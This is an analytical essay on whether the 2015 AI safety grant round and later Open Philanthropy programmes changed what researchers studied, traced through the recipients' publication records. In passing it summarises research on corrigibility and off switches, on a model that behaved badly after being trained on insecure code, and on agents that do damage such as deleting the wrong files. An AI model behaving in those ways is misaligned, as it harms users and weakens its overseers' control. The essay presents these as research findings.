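Dewey had relatively low confidence in his judgements because Open Philanthropy had not evaluated the projects in depth. He and Lempel were also assessing a round they had helped to run, and the institute's staff read the review before publication. Dewey and Lempel left most of the projects unnamed to protect reputations, so readers cannot check their groups against the recipients' papers or work out how much money went to projects that would have happened anyway. That amount could depend heavily on the Oxford–Cambridge centre,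 which received 22% of the total.

The verdict on the eight effective altruism grants isn't necessarily a criticism. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* mentions an earlier conclusion that the best way to promote a topic is to fund researchers already working on it. In its summary for Benja Fallenstein's project, MIRI proposes to "continue our preliminary efforts" on several problems. A grant may let a small nonprofit with little other income do more of the same work, which benefits the field even if nobody changes topic.

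In the review, Dewey and Lempel were less certain than Open Philanthropy had been in 2015 about what its money had paid for. About eight of the winning projects had been below the cutoff when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute, which fits the size of its grant: $1,186,000 would pay for eight project grants of average size. But Dewey and Lempel thought the institute might have funded some of the eight anyway by cutting the other projects' budgets. Judging by their first-year reports, six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

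The most relevant lesson for later funders was that researchers might present work they would have done anyway as AI safety research. Open Philanthropy had become "somewhat more concerned" about such proposals, which it contrasted with attempts to find or solve open problems in controlling AI and making it reliable. It did not accuse any recipient of relabelling work or estimate how common the problem was.

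It is hard to tell from the public summaries whether a grant changed what its recipient studied, so answering that requires checking the recipient's papers. André Platzer proposed to extend KeYmaera, his existing tool for verifying systems such as aircraft controls, to systems that contain more AI, which could be a new research problem or the next version of the same tool. Thomas Dietterich described his grant as the start of work on "unknown unknowns", events that a system's designers never anticipated, but recipients have every reason to stress novelty when a grant is announced.

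Open Philanthropy later recommended another $100,000 for the institute, mainly to run a further call for proposals, this time restricted to technical research.

### Papers, workshops and legitimacy

Open Philanthropy's best defence of the round is that its wider influence mattered more than the individual projects. It believed the call for proposals had prompted researchers in neighbouring fields to consider what they could do on safety, and had made the subject look more legitimate. It cited the institute's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops as an indication of how many people had come across these ideas.

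These numbers are weak evidence. The institute's web page on the programme lists 43 publications, probably the same ones, and several are working papers or technical reports. One of the reports dates from 2013, two years before the grants began. The workshop count includes events that recipients only took part in. Both figures cover only the winners, who would have published papers and gone to workshops anyway.

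Some individual events are more convincing. Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main scholarly societies, devoted his presidential address in February 2016 to making AI robust. That June, Jacob Steinhardt and other grant recipients held a workshop on reliable machine learning at the International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading venue for mainstream research. One participant reported to the institute that a research community was "coalescing nicely" around the workshop's questions. Open Philanthropy also thought the workshop had helped build the field, though Steinhardt was one of its advisers.

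The call reached many people who never received a grant. *Making AI Robust and Beneficial* brought it to readers of Communications of the ACM, computing's main professional magazine, and more than 250 unsuccessful teams thought about the subject enough to write at least a short proposal. In the Swedish study by Mancuso and Broström, losing applicants moved toward the topic of a call about as much as winners did. If the same happened here, a list of the 37 winners would miss most of the round's influence. The rejected proposals are confidential, so outsiders can't follow what those teams did next.

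It is also unclear how much of AI safety's legitimacy came from the grants. The open letter preceded them and helped persuade Musk to fund them. Open Philanthropy thought these events might be linked to later government calls for proposals. It thought its own contribution had probably added little to the field's legitimacy, since the round would have gone ahead without it. Lempel considered the result worth the money, but was less confident that it was worth the substantial time he spent on it.

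### What $60,000 a year can buy

Dewey and Lempel were surprised by how cheap many of the projects were. Many lasted three years and cost an average of about $60,000 a year, which they thought was less than the cost of one graduate student. The average of all 37 awards, spread over three years, comes to almost the same figure:

$6,704,830 ÷ 37 ÷ 3 ≈ $60,400.

Without the Oxford–Cambridge centre, it falls to about $48,000. The true annual figures are somewhat higher because some of the grants lasted only a year.

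The average award was about 6% of the extra $1 million a year that Myers estimated for redirecting a biomedical scientist. Even Russell's grant, spread over three years, was only $114,000 a year. Myers's estimates also refer to expected funding, which accounts for the chance of losing. The institute had $6.7 million for some 300 applicants, so expected funding averaged about $22,000 per applicant.

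There are two good reasons not to apply the NIH figures directly to AI. Myers's main result is a ratio, so the dollar amount should be lower where research is cheaper, and much of the work the institute funded needed little beyond people's time. Myers also estimated what it takes to change a scientist's next project, whereas a professor could accept $60,000 a year for a side project without changing the rest of the lab's research.

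The institute needed only 37 teams, and it could find them without persuading typical researchers, among people who were already worried about AI or whose work was already close to the topic. Such applicants didn't have to change their research much, which fits Open Philanthropy's suspicion that some of the work would have happened anyway.

Grants nearly always have to produce results, and Myers found it surprising that major funders pay scientists almost nothing simply to change what they study. The institute let academics spend their grants on summer salaries, research during sabbaticals and release from teaching, which could give them time to learn a new subject. They could also use the money to pay students and postdocs. For a professor who already had other funding, $60,000 a year could cover much of a student's costs, and a student at the start of a career has far less to give up by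 choosing a new problem.

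## What the 2015 recipients published before and after their grants

Open Philanthropy suspected that some recipients had carried on with work they would have done anyway, but its 2017 review did not name most of them. Checking this requires reading what the recipients published. Eight of them cover most of the range of recipients. Stuart Russell, Thomas Dietterich and Manuela Veloso were senior academics, and Stefano Ermon was a younger one. Owain Evans and Paul Christiano were starting their careers. Benja Fallenstein's group at MIRI already worked on AI risk full time. The eighth was a project at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, that studied systems that improve themselves.

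These eight recipients probably make the 2015 round look better than it was, because Open Philanthropy named six of them that year, all but MIRI and IDSIA, as examples of the kinds of research it was glad to see funded.

| Recipient | Main topics, 2012–2014 | 2015–2018 | 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | Probabilistic models, planning, detecting nuclear tests | Machines that learn what people want | The same, plus AI policy |
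| Dietterich | Ecology, anomaly detection | Anomaly detection, unfamiliar objects | Unfamiliar objects in deep learning |
| Ermon | Probabilistic inference | The same, plus satellite images and deep learning | Image generators, language models |
| Veloso | Service robots, robot soccer | Robots that describe what they did | AI in finance |
| Evans | How people infer each other's goals | Inferring preferences from imperfect choices | Honesty and misbehaviour in language models |
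| Christiano | Algorithms, quantum money, some AI risk | Training AI on human judgements | Overseeing very capable AI |
| Fallenstein's group | Self-reference, decision theory, corrigibility | Reasoning under logical uncertainty | Theory of agents, then mostly policy |
| IDSIA | Self-improving systems | The same, plus how to teach them | General intelligence |

The early papers are easy to connect to the grants through the Future of Life Institute's list of 43 publications, which runs to autumn 2016. The list is broad, however. For example, Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*, credits Russell's grant with a paper on Monte Carlo tree search, a general planning method with no special link to safety. Later papers are linked to the grants mostly by their subject.

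### New introductions to familiar methods

Ermon's project is the clearest case of continuation. In 2013 he and three colleagues published *Taming the Curse of Dimensionality*, about a basic difficulty in reasoning with probabilities. A model with 100 yes-or-no variables has 2^100 possible states, far too many to add up one by one. They instead imposed random conditions, such as "an even number of these 50 variables must be true", each of which rules out about half of the states. Suppose, for example, that the task is to count the states that obey a set of rules. If about one such state remains after 20 conditions, there were roughly 2^20, or a million, at the start.

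Conditions that involve many variables are slow to compute with, so in 2014 the same group began to study shorter ones. *Closing the gap between short and long XORs for model counting* (2016), one of four papers on the grant's list, continues that work. According to the Future of Life Institute's *How Self-Driving Cars Use Probability*, the paper shows that shorter conditions can give the same accuracy guarantees and make the computation much faster.

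The dates also suggest that the grant had little to do with these first papers. Two of the four appeared at a conference with a submission deadline in mid-September 2015, the month when most of the projects were due to start. A third was online in October. The money may have helped the researchers finish and present this work, but it can't have prompted it.

The setting changed, but Ermon kept using the same methods. Ermon's grant proposal opens with a self-driving car that must estimate whether a pedestrian will step into the road. Ermon (2017), in *Robust probabilistic inference engines for autonomous agents*, shows a diagram of a general problem-solving system and then adds that safety requires precise models and accurate reasoning. Accuracy does matter for safety, since a car that puts the chance of another driver cutting in at 1% when it is really 10% could kill someone. But the same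 argument would justify nearly any research on accurate inference.

For the second year, the team planned to extend its guarantees from probabilities to decisions, which would have been a larger step toward safety. Most of Ermon's later work was on other topics. His Stanford HAI profile, *Stefano Ermon*, lists research on satellite images, on systems that learn from a few examples, and on FlashAttention, a faster way to run a central operation in language models. He returned to a safety topic in 2023 as a co-author of *Direct Preference Optimization*, a popular method for training language models on people's preferences. The paper came out five years after the last 2015 grants ended and uses none of the techniques in his proposal, so there is little reason to credit the grant for it.

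The IDSIA project also built on an existing method. Bas Steunebrink and his colleagues proposed to study "experience-based AI", in which a system starts with a small amount of code, makes many small, reversible changes to itself, and keeps those that work in practice. The proposal describes such systems as having "recently" emerged. The first item on its publication list, *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, is a 2013 report on one of these systems by the same circle of researchers.

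The new question was how to teach such a system to stay within the limits its makers set. Kumar (2016) reports in *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink* that the team was working out what to teach it, in what order, and how to test its understanding. By autumn 2016 the team had drawn up requirements for teaching ethical values but hadn't published them. The three papers it published that year dealt with self-improvement, understanding and a theory of tasks. Steunebrink also co-founded an AI company, NNAISENSE, and in 2022 he co-authored *The Road to General Intelligence*, a book on how to build it. His central interest stayed the same throughout, and safety was one application of it.

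### People who already worked on AI risk

Fallenstein's group had even less reason to change direction. In January 2015, before the institute called for proposals, she and three others presented *Corrigibility*, which introduced the problem of building a system that lets people correct it. In its grant proposal, the group promised better models of corrigible agents.

The grant's best-known result was on a topic the proposal didn't name. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and others at MIRI, shows how a program could assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved or disproved. The probabilities count as sensible if no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits against the program while risking only a limited loss. MIRI thought a theory of this kind would help in understanding agents that reason about themselves. The group's entries on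 the institute's list include a forum post on corrigibility but no paper on it.

MIRI published more theory of this kind, including *Embedded Agency* (2019), then announced in early 2024 that it would prioritize policy and public communication. Its best-known recent publication is a 2025 book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI was committed to reducing AI risk before the grant and remained so afterwards, but the mathematical research that the grant supported is no longer its main activity.

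Christiano is sometimes hard to classify because he had been writing about AI risk for years before his 2015 grant, but his published record was mainly in theoretical computer science. In 2012, for example, he and Scott Aaronson published *Quantum Money from Hidden Subspaces*, on banknotes that the laws of physics prevent anyone from copying. In 2013 he worked with MIRI researchers on how a system could reason about the truth of its own statements. Anyone who compared only his journal and conference papers would miss this earlier interest and conclude that the grant had redirected him.

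*AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016) describes Christiano as a doctoral student at Berkeley with a $50,000 grant for "Counterfactual Human Oversight". He wanted a system to do what a human operator would have done, without needing the operator to be there. But the system may predict the operator wrongly, and some tasks are too complex for the operator to judge without help. In October 2016, the Future of Life Institute (2016) reported that he was writing an end-to-end description of how such a system would learn. He is not the first author of any of the 43 publications on the institute's list.

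His most influential paper from these years is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), with researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or a video game and chose the better one. The system learned a score r that predicted their choices:

chance that people prefer clip A = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) describes how researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which would be very difficult to specify in code. People watched pairs of short video clips of the robot and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. A model learned from these choices to score the robot's movements, and the robot practised to raise its score. The researchers needed about 900 choices to teach the backflip. AI companies later used versions of this method to train chatbots.

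The paper addresses the same broad problem as the grant, but the grant probably did little to cause it. Christiano went from his doctorate in 2017 to OpenAI, where he eventually ran the team on aligning language models, and later to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, according to Filan (2021), who interviewed him. OpenAI gave him collaborators and computing power that $50,000 could not have bought. He continued to work on the subject, and *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021) is a report on how to get a system to reveal what it knows when people can't check. He also influenced what others studied. The Future of Life Institute's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* takes up his problem of "informed oversight", which is how to train a system to report on its own work in a way that helps people evaluate it. For instance, someone evaluating a story written by a system may not notice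 that it is plagiarised.

Evans had worked on inferring goals since at least 2009, when he co-wrote *Help or Hinder*, which models how people tell from someone's movements whether they are helping or obstructing another person. His main early paper under the grant, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, applies similar methods to people who make mistakes. If someone who prefers healthy food walks past a doughnut shop, gives in and buys a doughnut, a system that assumes people always act in their own best interests will infer that this person wanted a doughnut all along. Evans and his colleagues also allowed for the possibility that the person was tempted or didn't know the shop was there. This paper too went to the conference with the September 2015 deadline, so he must have done much of the work before the grant began.

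After the grant, Evans changed topics within AI safety. *TruthfulQA* (2021) tests whether language models repeat common falsehoods, and *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that training a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Both concern what AI systems do when their training goes wrong. He received the grant just after finishing a doctorate at MIT, when many people leave research or take whatever post they can find. A grant at that stage may matter most because it lets someone stay in the field, though Evans's papers can't show whether he would have stayed without it.

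### Dietterich's proposal beside his papers

Dietterich is the best case for a close comparison because his thinking before the round is on record. In 2014 he talked to a GiveWell analyst about AI safety. GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014) says he was already studying "competence modeling", or giving machines a model of what they can and can't do. He also discussed machines that work alone but ask a person about difficult decisions, and he thought the main challenge was getting them to recognise those decisions.

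He told GiveWell that grants would probably make academics more interested in safety, though it might be hard to evaluate the proposals. A year later, between Musk's donation and the awards, Oregon State University quoted him as saying that the most realistic risks were basic mistakes, breakdowns and cyber attacks. His proposal fits this view, as it hardly mentions superintelligence and concentrates on systems that make mistakes in unfamiliar situations.

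Dietterich's earlier publications supplied many of the tools for his grant project. In 2013 he and four colleagues at Oregon State published *Systematic Construction of Anomaly Detection Benchmarks from Real Data*. Anomaly detectors look for items that don't fit a pattern, such as fraudulent payments or broken sensors. The team turned standard datasets into tests for these detectors, varying how common the anomalies were and how hard they were to spot. Dietterich also worked on a military-funded project to find employees who might be stealing information, and on models of bird migration.

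The table sets the main promises in the grant abstract beside this earlier work and what followed.

| What the abstract promised | Earlier work | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that behave safely when they meet a new kind of object | Competence modelling; anomaly detectors and tests for them | Experiments in 2016; a method with a guarantee in 2018 |
| Agents that learn to avoid risks nobody has modelled | Machines that consult people on hard decisions | Still a plan for the next stage in 2018 |
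| Systems that track more variables, so as to notice unexpected side effects | No obvious predecessor | Nothing in the first-year report |

The first year's work mixed old and new, and none of it required a grant for AI safety. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*, reports that the team rebuilt its anomaly tests, partly because reviewers had criticised an earlier draft of a journal article. The team also improved an existing detector called Isolation Forest, which divides the data at random and treats an item as unusual if it takes only a few divisions to separate it from the rest. The grant's first listed paper, *Finite Sample Complexity of Rare Pattern Anomaly Detection* (2016), explains why detectors of this kind need surprisingly little data.

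The experiments on new kinds of objects came closer to the proposal. The team used conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible labels and guarantees that the set will include the right one, say, 95% of the time. The guarantee holds only if new items come from the same source as the old ones. The team trained a deep network on photographs of ten kinds of things, including frogs and lorries, and then showed it small pictures from the computer game NetHack. The network assigned these pictures to the ten kinds with high confidence. Another type of classifier got worse as it received more training data. The team concluded that it needed new algorithms.

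*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (2018), which Dietterich wrote with four others, provides one. A detector gives each object a score for strangeness, and the system raises an alarm above some threshold. The difficulty is to choose a threshold that catches, say, 99% of unknown objects ("aliens") when nobody has a labelled collection of them. The paper assumes a large unlabelled sample, such as everything that cars see on the road, and an estimate of the share of aliens in it, a. For any threshold,

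share of sample below it = (1 − a) × share of known objects below it + a × share of aliens below it.

The first two shares are measurable, so one can solve for the third:

share of aliens below = [share of sample below − (1 − a) × share of known objects below] ÷ a.

Suppose aliens make up 10% of the sample, and 63.1% of the sample and 70% of known objects score below a threshold. Then the system will miss (0.631 − 0.9 × 0.7) ÷ 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%, of the aliens. It will also raise a false alarm for 30% of known objects, so guaranteeing safety with a poor detector may mean many false alarms. If the estimated share of aliens is too high, the threshold will be more cautious than necessary. With limited data, the shares below the threshold are also only estimates, and the paper calculates how much data the guarantee needs.

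Some of the research predated the phrase "unknown unknowns," which was new in 2015. But the 2018 paper differs from the earlier work in both its question and its mathematics. Dietterich's 2013 work examined which detectors perform well on a set of tests, while the 2018 paper addresses how to guarantee a level of safety against things nobody has tested. The most plausible reading is that the grant partly redirected his research, moving a long-standing interest toward a harder question.

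The change in Dietterich's research lasted at least until 2022, when he and Alex Guyer published *The Familiarity Hypothesis*. They argue that deep networks usually detect new objects by the absence of familiar features, without detecting what is new about them. Such a system may miss a strange object if something familiar is next to it. However, Dietterich had already wanted to study how machines recognise their own limits before 2015, so he might have done similar work a little later without the grant.

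### Established researchers who took up new problems

Russell's papers changed the most. In 2013 he co-wrote *NET-VISA*, which uses a probabilistic model to pick out earthquakes and possible nuclear tests from seismic signals. He had also published for decades on how a machine should divide its time between thinking and acting, and his grant applied that work to moral decisions. The main paper under the grant, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), builds on inverse reinforcement learning, but instead of only watching a person, the robot plays a game with them. Both are rewarded according to the person's goals, which only the person knows. Russell and his colleagues proved that the person's best strategy can be to teach the robot, which may involve behaving differently than they would alone.

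A second paper, *The Off-Switch Game*, is about corrigibility. A robot is considering an action and can take it, switch itself off for a value of zero, or announce its plan and wait for the person to decide. Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the person stops only bad plans, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the robot has a reason not to disable its off switch. A robot that is certain of its goal gains nothing by waiting. The argument depends on the person making good decisions. The problem is clearly different from those in Russell's earlier papers.

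Russell has continued to work on the subject. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which he co-wrote, trains an assistant for the game Minecraft that has to work out what a player wants to build. It is less clear whether the 2015 grant caused any of this. He had warned publicly about advanced AI in 2014 and helped write the research priorities on which the institute based its call for proposals. In 2016 he received far more money for a centre at Berkeley. He would probably have turned to the subject anyway, though the grant may have helped him start sooner.

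The grant seems more likely to have changed what Russell's students did. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the first author of both 2016 papers, had been working with Russell on planning. He now leads an AI alignment research group at MIT. Kumar reports that about 20 doctoral students and five undergraduates took Russell's course on "Human-Compatible AI" in spring 2016, and that a group continued to meet every week.

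Veloso used her existing robots to study a new question. The robots, called CoBots, guided visitors and carried things around her university building. They had no arms, so they had to ask passers-by to press lift buttons, and in 2012 she, Stephanie Rosenthal and Anind Dey published a study of how a robot should decide whom to ask. Her grant was titled "Explanations for Complex AI Systems" (Kumar, *AI Researcher Manuela Veloso*, 2016). In *Verbalization* (2016), she, Rosenthal and Sai Selvaraj turned a robot's record of its route into a spoken account. Users could choose a short summary or a description of every turn and distance, for the whole journey or one corridor.

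The robots and the maps were the same as before, but explaining past actions is a different problem from asking for help. Hers is among the stronger of the eight cases for a grant having changed what a researcher studied. The change did not last in that form. In 2018 she went to the bank JPMorgan to lead its AI research, and she has since published on finance, including *Generating Synthetic Data in Finance* (2020). A topic may disappear from someone's publications more because of a new employer than because of the grant, so her move doesn't show that she lost interest when the money ran out.

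Of the other recipients, Vincent Conitzer provides the strongest evidence that the round could redirect an established academic. He was an expert on game theory and voting methods, and in 2012 he published *Computing Game-Theoretic Solutions and Applications to Security*. His grant paid for a project with the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and others on building moral judgement into AI. The team planned to find out which features of a situation people consider morally relevant, then use voting theory to combine their judgements.

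One result was *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, by Rachel Freedman, Conitzer and three others. Programmes that match kidney donors to patients often have several ways to arrange the largest possible number of transplants. The team asked people to choose between pairs of imaginary patients who differed in age, health and drinking habits, estimated how much each feature mattered to them, and used these weights to break ties. Conitzer already knew a lot about kidney exchange, but taking the moral weights from surveys was new.

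Conitzer has continued in this direction for a decade. In 2024 he, Freedman, Russell and others published *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, on how to train AI when people disagree about what it should do. Freedman, a Duke student at the time of the kidney project, had meanwhile gone to Berkeley for a doctorate on AI safety with Russell. Conitzer's case therefore includes both an established researcher changing direction and a student entering the field. But he had already written *Crowdsourcing Societal Tradeoffs* before the institute announced its awards. That paper, which he presented in May 2015, is about combining people's opinions on questions such as how much petrol use is as bad as producing a bag of rubbish.

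Daniel Weld's research also changed, though not in the way he had proposed. In 1994 he and Oren Etzioni had written about making software obey something like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. By 2012 he was working on crowdsourcing and on extracting facts from text. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Daniel Weld*, describes a project on planning systems that can't distinguish good side effects from bad ones, which would have returned him to his 1994 topic. But the Future of Life Institute's *Explainable AI* (2017) features his work on how AI systems can explain themselves through dialogue. He was still studying explanation in 2021, when *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, by Weld and others, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice whether or not it was right. The grant may have brought him back to safety, but explainable AI was also attracting government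 money by then.

### What else changed in 2016

In June 2016, less than a year into the grants, six researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They took worries about AI that had seemed remote or philosophical and turned them into five problems that a machine-learning researcher could work on:

- how to stop a system from causing harmful side effects
- how to stop it from finding loopholes in its goal
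- how to supervise it when people can check only a small part of what it does
- how to let it explore without doing anything disastrous
- how to make it cope with situations that differ from its training

*Concrete Problems* became one of the field's standard references, and later work by several recipients fits its headings very well. Dietterich's work on unfamiliar objects belongs under the last problem, Christiano's work on oversight under the third, and Weld's original project under the first. Their papers from 2017 onward may reflect the influence of *Concrete Problems* and not only the grants, since the recipients, their students or their reviewers had read it.

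"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" can't have influenced the proposals, which the recipients wrote more than a year earlier. The paper also wasn't independent of the grant round. Two of its six authors, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, held 2015 grants, and the lead author, Dario Amodei, had sat on the review panel. Some of them might have written it without the competition, but the paper and the grants came from the same small group of people. If the round contributed to the paper, some of the round's influence also reached unsuccessful applicants through it.

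Deep learning influenced the recipients' research more than the grants did. Few of the projects dealt with it in 2015, but within a few years Ermon, Dietterich, Evans and Christiano had all turned to it, as had most of their colleagues. This changed which safety problems seemed urgent. Once language models could hold a conversation, Evans did not need a grant to see that it made sense to study whether their answers were true.

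The new industry laboratories also changed researchers' careers. OpenAI opened in December 2015, and DeepMind was expanding. They offered salaries, colleagues and computing power that a $60,000-a-year grant could not match. Christiano's publications changed when he moved to OpenAI, as did Veloso's when she moved to JPMorgan. Both moved while the last of the three-year grants were still running or had just ended.

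### Data that could settle the question

The eight histories suggest that recipients commonly continued their earlier work, and that most of the clearest changes built on something the recipient had already begun. They can't show how common each outcome was among all 37 projects, and a sample with more lawyers and economists might look different. They also can't separate the effect of a grant from the effects of deep learning, new employers or *Concrete Problems*, because the list of rejected applicants, who experienced the same developments, is not public.

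The institute required every applicant to send a full list of publications, and second-stage applicants also had to list all current and pending grants for the team's senior members. An independent researcher with access to these files could check whether winners already had money for similar work and whether rejected applicants later found it. Publishing only the totals would protect the rejected applicants' privacy.

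The fairest comparison would use projects close to the cutoff, including the eight or so winners that were below it until Open Philanthropy contributed. The proposals that Amodei supported would also be useful. Four of them won, and Open Philanthropy reports that the panel rejected another four in the second round. Because the same reviewer supported them all, the rejected proposals are an unusually good match for the four winners.

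The study would need to compare each person's methods and references as well as titles, preferably using judges who didn't know who had won. It should also follow the students and postdocs named in the budgets, since much of the effect may have been on them, judging by Russell's and Conitzer's groups. Even then, the sample would be small. If four of eight winners near the cutoff had changed topics and only two of eight losers had, the difference could easily be due to chance. A convincing answer would probably require several funders to share their files on AI safety competitions so that the results could be pooled.

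## Open Philanthropy's centres, fellowships and problem lists, 2016–2025

Open Philanthropy added $1.2 million to the 2015 round and then began making much larger AI safety grants of its own. It soon became the field's biggest funder. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

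Over ten years, Open Philanthropy tried three ways of getting more people to work on AI safety. It gave large grants to groups it had picked itself, paid for students' doctorates, and published lists of problems and invited proposals.

| Programme | Amount | Who chose the research topics |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley centre, 2016 and 2021 | $17.5 million in two five-year grants | The centre's researchers |
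| OpenAI, 2017 | $30 million over three years | OpenAI, with a board seat for the funder |
| Doctoral fellowship, 2018–2022 | $8.7 million for 40 students | The students |
| 2021 call | $16.6 million | Applicants, within four directions |
| 2023 call | $25 million | Applicants, within one type of test |
| 2025 call | About $40 million planned | Applicants, mostly within 21 areas |

### Large grants to Berkeley and OpenAI

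In August 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years for Stuart Russell to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy (2016) hoped the centre would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps build a career in it, and that people already in the field would have more time for it. It also thought that a well-funded centre at a major university would help establish the subject within computer science.

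The centre probably depended on the grant. Russell had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from DARPA and $1.5 million, spread over ten years, from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation. Most of that was already committed or soon would be. Open Philanthropy understood that he wouldn't announce a centre of this kind without substantial new money, and it knew of no other funder likely to provide it soon. Russell had applied to the National Science Foundation for $7–10 million, but competition for those grants was strong.

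Russell had already changed his own research by then, so the grant's effect is better judged by the people around him. The centre began with seven other senior researchers from Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan, including the roboticists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths. Two of the seven, Bart Selman and Michael Wellman, held 2015 grants. The centre received $1.1 million a year, about what Myers estimated it would take to redirect a single biomedical scientist. Split among eight professors, that was hardly enough to redirect each one's career, but it could pay for students.

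When it made the grant, Open Philanthropy forecast a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of its technical advisers. A centre could meet both of these sensible goals without any researcher changing which problems they studied. Open Philanthropy was evidently satisfied, because in January 2021 it recommended a renewal worth $11,955,246 over five years. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) gives the renewal's purpose as more research and student training.

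The grant to OpenAI was more than five times the size of the first Berkeley grant and had much less to do with research topics. OpenAI, then a non-profit, had approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead offered $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could spend as it liked. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with another board member.

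Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) bases the case for the grant on the partnership with OpenAI. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for research on alignment, or getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. Open Philanthropy also expected safety work to gain legitimacy if a leading laboratory did it. Most of OpenAI's work at the time was on making AI more capable, so much of the money presumably went to that.

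The grant's effects are hard to determine. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, OpenAI's best-known safety paper of that year, came out three months after the award, too soon for the grant to have prompted it. Defenders have argued that OpenAI would have started up regardless and, without the $30 million, would probably have raised its next round of money sooner. Critics answer that extra money lets a laboratory run more experiments and so speeds up AI. If the defenders are right, any effect on research topics came through Karnofsky's influence on the board, which outsiders can't observe.

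Open Philanthropy planned to ask each year whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did, but the people best placed to answer were close to one another. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these relationships when it announced the grant.

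### A fellowship without set topics

The Open Phil AI Fellowship paid for up to five years of a doctorate in AI. It advertised a stipend of $40,000 a year on top of tuition and fees (Bergal, 2021, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*).

Open Philanthropy did not restrict fellows' research topics. Its guidance for applicants listed examples in three groups: learning what people want, making systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions, and understanding how trained systems work inside. But it also encouraged applications on other topics, because it wanted fellows to work out for themselves which research was most valuable. It selected them partly for their interest in making AI's long-term effects a central focus of their research.

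Open Philanthropy chose the first seven fellows of its AI Fellowship from more than 180 applicants (*Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*, 2018).

| Fellow | Interests in 2018 | Later research |
|---|---|---|
| Aditi Raghunathan | Systems that are provably reliable under attack | Reliability of large models |
| Ruth Fong | Explaining what happens inside neural networks | The same |
| Felix Berkenkamp | Robots that learn without doing anything dangerous | The same, then machine learning for industry |
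| Chris Maddison | Mathematical tools for training models | The same, with some work on the risks of AI agents |
| Jon Gauthier | How people learn and understand language | Language in the brain |
| Michael Janner | Flexible problem-solving in machines | Planning with learned models |
| Noam Brown | AI for games such as poker | AI for the game Diplomacy, then reasoning models at OpenAI |

Raghunathan, Fong and Berkenkamp all did work that fits Open Philanthropy's examples, but all three had started it before the award, so the fellowship paid for them to continue. Raghunathan had already co-written *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018), which puts a limit on how much harm an attacker can do by slightly altering a picture. In 2017 Fong and her supervisor published a way to find the part of a picture that a network relies on, by blurring regions until the network no longer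 recognises the object. Berkenkamp's *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* also dates from 2017.

Maddison is the only one of the seven who seems to have moved into safety research from another area. In 2023 he co-wrote *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*, which tests AI agents on simulated tools to see whether they do damage, such as deleting the wrong files. That was five years after the award, when many researchers were becoming interested in agents, so the fellowship may have had little influence on this work. He also co-supervised Dami Choi, whom Open Philanthropy chose as a fellow in 2020.

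Gauthier, Janner and Brown mostly worked on other things. Brown's research is the least expected from a safety fellowship, since he became known for making AI systems better at strategy and reasoning. The terms allowed this because fellows were to do whatever they thought would most improve the outcome of AI progress, and a fellow could reasonably conclude that more capable systems would help.

So if reliability and interpretability count as safety, four of the seven later did some work on it, and three of those four were already doing it. Counting only research on systems much more capable than people would leave one or two at most.

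The fellowship later became much harder to get into. In 2019 Open Philanthropy accepted eight of more than 175 applicants, a slightly larger share than the year before, but in 2021 it accepted only four of 397. With that much choice, a funder can pick students who are sure to work on safety anyway. The more carefully it does so, the less of its fellows' safety work it will have caused, even though its record will look better. Students who already had funding could also apply, and for them the main attraction was probably the other fellows, whom Open Philanthropy planned to bring together once or twice a year.

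Open Philanthropy counts its support for MATS, which trains people for careers in AI safety, among its best early grants. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to the student side project that became MATS. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the first cohort had five fellows, and the programme now runs several cohorts a year of about 100. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security. But it admits only 4–7% of applicants, and people who apply to a safety programme already want to work on safety. Many may still have needed the training to get a job in the field, but showing how many would require a comparison with rejected applicants.

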